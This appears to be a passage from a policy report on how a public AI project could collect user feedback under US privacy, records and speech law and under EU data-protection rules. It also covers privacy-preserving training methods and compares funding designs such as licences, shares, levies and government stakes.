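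The main obstacle is the Privacy Act of 1974. Congress rushed to turn a government committee's principles for handling personal data into law during the televised Watergate hearings, according to Barnes and Bernstein's *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026). Most of the Act's rules, set out in U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, apply only to a "system of records", from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. The agency must actually look people up this way, according to ACUS's *Privacy Act*, a federal legal guide. Developers could therefore avoid most of the Act by storing conversations without names and never searching them by person, but then the assistant couldn't look up the woman to help with her application over several weeks.

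In that case, the agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by a statute or a presidential order. Helping her apply for benefits would qualify. Training a model might not, unless Congress or the president made it one of the agency's purposes. The agency must also tell her what it will do with her information. Before it starts sharing records in a new way, it must publish a notice and allow 30 days for comments. The Postal Service published such a notice when it wanted to add chat analytics to its customer records (USPS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025)).

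These steps mostly cause delay, but they can also prevent an agency from sharing old conversations. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that an agency couldn't share information for a purpose it hadn't mentioned when collecting the information. An agency that only later decided to send conversations to an outside developer might therefore have to leave out the ones it already had.

The newspaper letter is a harder problem. The Act forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion and protest. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* explains that this applies even outside a system of records, so an agency can't avoid the ban by leaving conversations unindexed. The Act makes exceptions for records that a statute or the person concerned has expressly authorised. An agency may generally keep what someone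 volunteers, so the woman's own letter is probably safe to use if she has agreed to training. But if she mentions that her neighbour organised a protest, the neighbour hasn't authorised a record of it. Developers would have to remove such passages, which automatic filters would sometimes miss, or ask Congress for an exemption.

Asking users what they thought of an answer can require permission. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people the same questions. Approval often takes six months or more, although routine customer surveys have a faster route. A standard set of questions about why an answer failed probably needs approval, whereas a private company could rewrite those questions in an afternoon. An open chat box is probably exempt because people decide for themselves what to write.

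Records law affects how long an agency keeps a conversation. If the conversation counts as a federal record, the agency can delete it only on a schedule approved by the National Archives. Agencies haven't treated their own staff's conversations consistently. GSA logged the prompts its staff sent to an early chatbot but didn't classify the conversations as federal records (FedScoop). GSA says agencies using USAi, its later platform, can use the logs to meet their records duties before the system automatically deletes them.

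Anyone can also request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency could withhold the woman's name and diagnosis, but someone would have to check the text first, which would make a large archive expensive to keep. Some agencies reduce such risks by keeping sensitive material out of AI tools. HHS, the federal health department, forbids its staff to enter personal or health information into ChatGPT. A benefits assistant could hardly do the same, since the woman's diagnosis is part of her question.

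### Police requests and political answers

The Constitution's limits on searches would protect the woman less than she might expect. Police generally need a warrant to get the contents of private messages from a company, but she gave this conversation to the government. Under the Privacy Act, the agency may pass it to a law-enforcement body without a judge's approval if the head of that body asks for it in writing. Courts might decide that the Constitution requires more, as the Supreme Court did in 2018 for location records held by telephone companies.

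The Privacy Act's exceptions for law enforcement are also wide. In the 1980s the FBI investigated a schoolboy who had written to 169 countries for information for an encyclopedia he was compiling. He argued that the FBI's file on him violated the Act's limit on records of speech, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 1990. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a summary by the privacy campaign group EPIC, adds that agencies have got round the Act's rules on sharing records by describing disclosures as "routine uses".

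The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so other immigrants have the most reason to be careful. In August 2025 the IRS gave immigration officers the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and a federal judge found that November that the IRS had probably broken tax law. People who heard about this could reasonably doubt that a benefits assistant would keep their address private.

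Speech law mostly limits how the assistant may treat its users. The government can generally choose what to say in its own voice, so officials could have America.gov avoid whole subjects. On its first day, the chatbot said official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, which contradicted the president. A day later, it answered the same question by saying it didn't comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that nobody knew whether the administration had changed it. The chatbot continued to contradict the president about inflation.

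It would be riskier for a government-run assistant to help people write letters praising the president but refuse to help with critical ones. Courts would probably treat that as viewpoint discrimination, which private companies are free to practise. A public project would therefore need to test for political bias before it trained on users' ratings of political answers. Even if its lawyers approved, an unexplained change like the one at America.gov would give people a reason to distrust the assistant's later answers.

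### Europe and international bodies

A private company in the EU can often train on conversations on the basis of "legitimate interest", one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company must need the data for a lawful purpose, and people's rights must not outweigh its interest. The EU's data-protection board accepted in December 2024 that this ground could cover AI training.

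Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, because the GDPR leaves legislators to decide what an authority may do with people's data. An authority can instead rely on a public task laid down in law. A parliament that founded an AI project could make training one of the project's tasks, and would have to do so only once. Consent is also possible, but it must be freely given, and people may worry that refusing will hurt their application. The woman's diagnosis and political opinions get extra protection, so the project would need her explicit consent or a more specific law.

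A state-owned company that sold an assistant commercially might still be able to claim a legitimate interest, since selling subscriptions isn't an official task. But state-aid rules are more lenient towards a public laboratory that gives its work away, so founders could have to choose between easier access to data and easier access to subsidies.

The EU's own institutions follow a separate data protection regulation from 2018, which doesn't include legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data. Their supervisor can be strict and slow. It began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft's office software in 2021, found several breaches in March 2024, and declared the problems fixed in July 2025.

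An international organisation would mostly follow its own rules, because its treaty would normally protect it from national regulators and courts. CERN, for example, has its own data-privacy policy. But the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations much as it does to foreign countries. In 2025 the European Commission let personal data flow freely to the European Patent Organisation, its first such decision for an international body. An AI project would probably need strict rules and an independent supervisor to get the same approval. Its users would also need somewhere to complain, since they might not be able to sue.

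### What people did after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had leaked them. Researchers could then compare people's behaviour before and after they learned about the data collection.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", over 32 months. Average monthly views fell 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Using a statistical model that allowed for the existing trend, Penney estimated an immediate drop of more than 30%. Without the article on Hamas, which had enormous peaks in views during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%.

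The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Views kept rising at about the same rate as before if the Hamas article is included, but without it, an increase of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decrease of about 26,000. Penney compared these articles with other groups of articles but had no true control group, since everyone could have heard about the surveillance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the drop look larger.

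*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. People rated how sensitive each term was and whether it might get someone into trouble with the government. Searches for terms that might cause such trouble fell both in the United States and abroad, according to Priceonomics. Searches for personally embarrassing terms fell abroad but not in the United States. Americans may have worried more about becoming suspects than about officials learning their secrets.

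Most people went on reading and searching, so The Intercept (2016) overstated the findings when it cited both studies as proof that mass surveillance crushes free thought. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2015), 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat since the disclosures. Self-reports like this are less reliable than records of what people did.

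These people were using Google and Wikipedia, so private services have this problem too. A government assistant would probably make it worse, because the government would receive every question directly. Even so, a drop the size of Wikipedia's would do little damage to feedback. If 19% of questions about a sensitive subject disappeared, the project would need about 23% more time to collect the same number. The damage would be much greater if one group stayed away altogether. If no undocumented immigrants used the assistant, for example, collecting feedback for longer wouldn't show how it fails them.

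### What people tell pollsters

Surveys mostly ask whether people trust governments to regulate AI, not whether they would trust one with a private conversation. In early 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust. The share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% distrusted it.

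The polling company Ipsos put slightly different statements to about 23,000 people in 30 countries that spring. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", but only 31% of Americans did. Across the 30 countries, an average of 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The gap between the two averages is poor evidence that people would prefer a government assistant, because one statement is about regulation and the other is about data protection. Ipsos also surveyed people online, which in poorer countries tends to leave out rural and less educated people.

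Americans seem to distrust the government and companies about equally on AI. In a Pew survey of 5,410 adults, published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. A public project that worked with companies could face both kinds of distrust. In a British survey of about 3,500 people, also published in 2025, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with companies to train AI.

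Trust therefore seems to depend more on the country than on whether the assistant is publicly owned. Many Indians might trust an assistant run by their government from the start, while the Greek government might have to build that trust over time.

### Courts can reach private conversations too

People who avoid a government assistant for privacy reasons may be overestimating how private the alternatives are. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The order covered chats from most consumer accounts, including those users had deleted, and data from many business customers who used the API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

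OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The judge later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million past conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. None of those users was accused of anything. Investigators can also seek one person's data. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in a child-abuse case.

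Companies can lose business over how long they keep data. Zvi lists "data retention issues" with Claude Fable as one of several reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, so it is unclear how much effect those issues had on their own.

A private assistant still puts one more party between the user and the state. OpenAI can challenge a demand in court, as it did with the preservation order, and has a commercial reason to do so. An agency that receives a request from another agency has much less reason to resist.

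### How much could a trusted service still learn?

A public project could protect its users in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they leave for training.

| Remedy | Feedback it preserves | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent public corporation | Potentially all of it | The law that keeps ministers and police out |
| Opt-in donation | Full conversations, but only from volunteers | That nobody uses them for anything else |
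| Deletion by default | Ratings and simple counts | That the deletion really happens |
| Processing hidden from the operator | Combined results from many people | The software and the chips |
| Aggregate analysis | Common subjects and problems | The program that reads the conversations |

The law creating an independent corporation could bar ministers from accessing its data and require police to get a warrant. The corporation would still have to respect users' speech rights. In 1995 the US Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was bound by the First Amendment even though Congress had declared it wasn't a government agency. Legal independence also gives little protection against a hostile legislature. Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in July 2025, and the corporation announced within weeks that it would close.

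Opt-in donation fits the law best, because the person has authorised the record. If 2% of a million weekly users donated one conversation each, the project would get 20,000 a week, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in about 6,700 conversations. But people with the most sensitive problems would probably donate least. If donors changed their minds, the project could leave their conversations out of the next training run, but it couldn't easily remove what an existing model had learned from them.

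A service that deletes conversations can still count how many people rated an answer as helpful. It could also have another model score each conversation before deleting it, and keep only the score. In the United States, the Privacy Act might still apply, because it defines "maintain" to include collecting and using information. Developers who kept only scores could also tell that something had gone wrong, but they couldn't read the conversation to find out what.

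A project can learn from data that its staff never see. With federated learning, each person's phone trains a small model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the weights. Phones can also disguise these changes. If one phone needs to send 5 and another 3, they can agree on a random number, say 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 12 and −4. It can't work out either original number from these, but they still add up to 8. Google has used such methods to improve its phone keyboard's predictions.

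A frontier model is far too large to train on a phone. A project could instead use sealed servers that process a conversation without letting the operator read it, and let outside experts inspect the software. Apple built servers like this in 2024 to answer requests from its phones. A grading program could run on the project's servers and release only totals. The project would also need to stop a trained model from repeating its training data. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training, so that no single example has much influence on the result. The noise also makes the model less capable. Google's VaultGemma, a small model trained from scratch this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

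Analysing conversations in aggregate is the most practical way to find out what people need. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries. Claude then names each group, and staff see only groups that include enough different people. In a test on artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

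With a tool like this, a benefits agency could discover that thousands of people misunderstood the same answer about disability payments. Its developers could then write fictional conversations about the problem and train on those. They wouldn't see the exact wording of people's corrections, and they would miss most rare failures because the tool hides small groups. Minimum group sizes protect individuals, but they don't stop a government from looking for groups. The police might find it very useful to know that 5,000 people in one city had asked for help organising protests, even if the report named nobody.

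## Could a public project get revenue and users without running a product business?

Most plans for a public AI project would leave at least some of the selling to others. Companies might pay for the right to sell the project's model, investors might buy shares in the project, or a government might take a portion of what private AI companies earn. Under these arrangements, the money and the user feedback can go to different organizations, because whoever answers users' requests gets the records first.

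### CFG's European laboratory

CFG's "CERN for AI" would distribute its models in three stages. It would publish the weights of its early models for free. Once a model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to approved companies, which would fund research in return and run the services themselves. It would create a product team and serve customers directly only when a model was too dangerous even to license. CFG thinks this last stage could pay for the research and leave a surplus for member countries.

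The laboratory would therefore earn nothing from its safest models and the most from its riskiest. This would give its board a financial reason to call a model too dangerous to publish, so someone who doesn't benefit from the income should make that decision.

Taxpayers would pay for most of the laboratory in its early years. About €25 billion of the €30 billion to €35 billion budget would go on data centres. CFG suggests renting out spare chips, but this wouldn't raise much. If the laboratory rented out a tenth of its capacity at a price that recovered the cost over four years (about how long CFG expects chips to last), it would earn roughly €0.6 billion a year, or 5% to 6% of its yearly costs. Companies could also contribute money, staff or data to particular programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property. CFG's preferred legal form, an EU joint undertaking, can pay dividends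 if its governing board agrees.

CFG also proposes "systems engineers", technical staff who would visit companies and public bodies to find out what they need. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7% to 9% of its research budget on such staff in 2017. The same share of the €5 billion to €10 billion left after paying for the data centres would fund several hundred of them for three years. They could watch a hospital use the model and report what went wrong, though they couldn't see millions of conversations.

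### Forethought's shares and Belfield's partnership

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project that would raise money by selling shares. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founding countries would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages to finance successive training runs. If each percentage point cost $1 billion and the 10% were given away, the project would raise $90 billion, of which the United States would pay $52 billion.

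Private investors would buy these shares only if they expected a profit, so the project could hardly avoid selling products. But releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and approval from two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any release, and investors might fund a model that the founders then refused to sell. The draft treaty gives the project ownership of its models but doesn't mention records of how people use them, so the contract with the developer would have to cover those records.

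Belfield's partnership would start with one pilot model, and the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. They could serve the model from the partnership's own computers, or give the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares these licensees to nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant under supervision. Licensees could offer a faster local service, but central serving makes the model harder to steal and would give the partnership all the usage records.

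### Bostrom's open shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy their shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes. The companies would keep their sales and user data, so development would still benefit from both revenue and user feedback. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 moved the industry a little closer to this design.

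Bostrom argues that open shares would also be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, while he estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92. This is a fair point against a purely American project, but it is weak against an international project that gave shares to many countries.

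His design also does little to help a government that wants to build its own model, because a shareholder gets votes and perhaps dividends, but not the company's user conversations.

### What a licence might earn

In an invented example, private sellers charge $5 per million tokens for a public project's model and sell 2,000 trillion tokens a year. They keep 70% of the sales to cover computers, marketing and profit. With the volume counted in millions of tokens, the project earns:

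```
licence income = price × volume × (1 − sellers' share)
               = $5 × 2 billion × 0.3
               = $3 billion a year
```

That is about a quarter of what CFG's laboratory would cost each year. The project couldn't simply demand a larger share, because the sellers could offer a free open model instead. Suppose the project's model sells for $5 per million tokens, and customers would pay $3 for the best open model, which costs the same to run. A seller would then pay the project at most the $2 difference, or 40% of the price. If a new open model could sell for $4, that maximum would fall to $1, or 20%.

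| What happens | Sellers' yearly sales | Project's share | Licence income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions hold | $10 billion | 30% | $3 billion |
| The price halves and volume stays the same | $5 billion | 30% | $1.5 billion |
| The price halves and volume triples | $15 billion | 30% | $4.5 billion |
| A better open model weakens the project's position | $10 billion | 15% | $1.5 billion |
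| The project releases nothing new and loses three-quarters of its volume | $2.5 billion | 30% | $0.75 billion |

A guaranteed minimum payment would protect the project from the worst of these outcomes and make it easier to sign long-term contracts for chips. Sellers would probably ask for a larger share of the sales in return.

The licence could also require sellers to send back some conversations, and a very small fraction would be enough. If an average session used 10,000 tokens, the sellers would handle 200 billion sessions a year. One in 10,000 of those would be 20 million, enough to give the project a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in about 6.7 million sessions. The sample would be less varied than you'd expect from its size, because it would leave out most business customers and people who refused to share their conversations. But a project that already had public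 funding might do well to accept a few percentage points less of the sales in return for good data.

### Government customers, donated data and a levy

Governments could promise to buy the project's service before it exists. This would supply expert feedback but not much money. At $30 a month each, a million government users would bring in $360 million a year, about 3% of the cost of CFG's laboratory.

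With open release, the project gets no money but might still get some feedback, the reverse of a licence without a data clause. Anyone could run the model, and the project could ask users to send back conversations that went badly. Companies that host the model would have little reason to share their users' conversations, since they could use them to improve their own versions. A free website like the one behind WildChat would probably collect more feedback.

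A levy on private AI companies' revenue would raise much more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that pace. A levy of 11% to 12% would pay for all of CFG's laboratory. A European government could tax only sales in Europe, so it would need a much higher rate.

If the companies' revenue tripled, the levy would also triple the project's budget, without the new vote that an ordinary appropriation would need. The project would stop falling further behind the companies in money from sales, but not in money from investors.

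A levy on revenue takes money even from companies that make a loss. If Anthropic had paid a 10% levy in the third quarter without raising its prices, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $2.3 billion. The companies would lobby hard against a tax that paid for their competitor.

### The American debate about public stakes

In early June 2026, President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

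Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much and introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A national fund would hold the shares and pay for dividends, housing and other public needs, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains. Bostrom wants governments to promise investors that they will never impose a tax like this.

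Anthropic made its own offer in October. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund it owns if shareholders agreed. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund could give money to charities or directly to groups of people, but the government would have no say over it.

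Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government little control and no access to ChatGPT conversations.

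By late November the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The examples include chipmakers, mining companies and U.S. Steel, but no frontier AI developer. Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, though he had said on 23 November that he worried about insider-trading law. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the administration had bought its stakes without approval from Congress and that he expects the new Democratic majority to investigate them in 2027. Public stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic therefore still seem to be only an idea, which now faces a more hostile Congress.

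At recent valuations, a 5% government stake in Anthropic would be worth about $100 billion, and the same stake in OpenAI about $62 billion. Selling a tenth of those shares each year would raise about $16 billion, more than CFG's laboratory would cost. But the American proposals are mainly meant to share wealth rather than build a public model. A government that spent the money on a public model would also own shares in competing companies, and those shares might lose value if the model won customers from those companies.

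### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who sells | Who sees the usage data | What probably fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's laboratory | Taxpayers, later also licensees | Licensed companies; the laboratory for the riskiest models | Mostly the licensees | Public funding after the first three years |
| Forethought's international project | Member governments and other shareholders | The project | The project or its contractor | The ban on rival training |
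| Belfield's partnership | Allied governments, companies and investors | The partnership or national licensees | Whoever serves the model | The agreement to set it up |
| Bostrom's open shares | Private and public shareholders | Companies | Companies | The promise not to seize or punitively tax them |
| Wholesale licence | Users, through the sellers | Private sellers | Sellers, unless the licence says otherwise | The model's lead over free ones |
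| Governments as first customers | Public agencies | The project | The project, within secrecy rules | Agencies' yearly budgets |
| Open release with voluntary data return | Taxpayers or donors | Anyone | Hosts; the project sees donations | The supply of donated data |
| Public stakes in companies | Companies' existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys | Companies | Companies | The separation between shareholder and regulator |
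| Levy on AI revenue | AI companies and their customers | Companies | Companies | Political support for the levy |

A government could combine a levy with a group of government users. The levy would supply money that grows with the industry, and the users would supply feedback that the project can keep. Neither requires the project to win customers from ChatGPT. This combination seems more promising than relying on a wholesale licence, which pays well only if the model is already better than the free ones.

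### Would a ban on rivals make the loss harmless?

Under Forethought's proposal, member countries would stop companies from training models with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. If the ban worked, the project could keep up with those companies without revenue or user feedback.

However, the ban would leave companies a lot of room. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, a company could train a model without permission using twice as much compute as Grok 4. It could keep selling that model and improving it with what it learned from users. Better methods would also let companies do more with the same compute, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. Forethought therefore expects the limit to change, but each reduction would take more business from companies and make them fight the ban harder.

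Countries outside the agreement are a bigger problem. China might accept the loss of AI-related trade, and its companies would then keep both their revenue and their user feedback. Bostrom points out that founding an international project does not by itself stop competitors, and he doubts there is the political will for a binding ban.

American politics gives some support to that doubt. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in the midterms may improve its chances, but Trump could still veto it. The proposed ban would also be easier to explain to voters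 than one that exempted a single government project.

Belfield proposes a softer method, in which chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time. Companies could still legally train on older chips, but they would gradually fall behind. However, companies such as Anthropic have already signed multi-year compute contracts. Governments would have to override some of these contracts, wait for them to end, or pay the companies to give up their chips.

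Even a perfect ban wouldn't give the project revenue or feedback on where its models fail. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so the project would need more money than they do. If the ban collapsed after a few years, the companies would still have their customers, engineers and many of their chips, and could soon start larger runs. A ban would make losing the revenue and feedback loops much less dangerous while it lasted, but a project that relied on it would be badly prepared for its end.

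### Does contracting out return the advantage to the contractor?

Under Forethought's proposal, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the project's models under contract. One objection is that the company's staff would learn how to train the models, see their failures and use each model to build the next. The project might own the weights and still be unable to improve them without the company, which could then raise its price or resist instructions.

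Bostrom describes how the US government controls defence companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. The government is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, places officials in their factories, and can make them fill its orders first. A public project could use the same methods, and officials inside an AI company could see records of failures that would never appear in a quarterly report.

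The government's position as the main customer is the hardest part of the defence model to reproduce in AI. Anthropic earned $17 billion in a single quarter, mostly from private customers, so it could refuse a government contract it disliked. Defence companies also have power of their own. Bostrom notes that they spend heavily on lobbying, hire former officials and spread their factories across important political districts. Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which has Lockheed Martin as its lead contractor, but admits that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

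If a ban on rival training meant that only the project could approve the largest training runs, an AI company that wanted to work on them would need the project as much as the project needed the company. The project could credibly threaten to replace a company if it had two or three capable ones to choose from, but if there were only one, it would have traded a competitive market for a single supplier that it couldn't easily dismiss.

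The project could also use the contract to limit its dependence on the contractor. It should own the computers and usage records as well as the weights, and it should employ enough engineers to run the model and continue its post-training if the contractor left. It could also pay a second company to reproduce part of the work. This would be expensive, and the contractor's staff would still take much of what they had learned with them.

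CFG's plan would avoid some of this by having in-house teams build the laboratory's largest and most sensitive models. That keeps the knowledge inside the laboratory only if it can hire the people it needs. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has the legal form that CFG recommends and was running ten months after it was proposed, but it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023. CFG blames restrictions that EuroHPC chose for itself and unclear responsibility for hiring. A laboratory that copied those restrictions would probably depend on contractors anyway.
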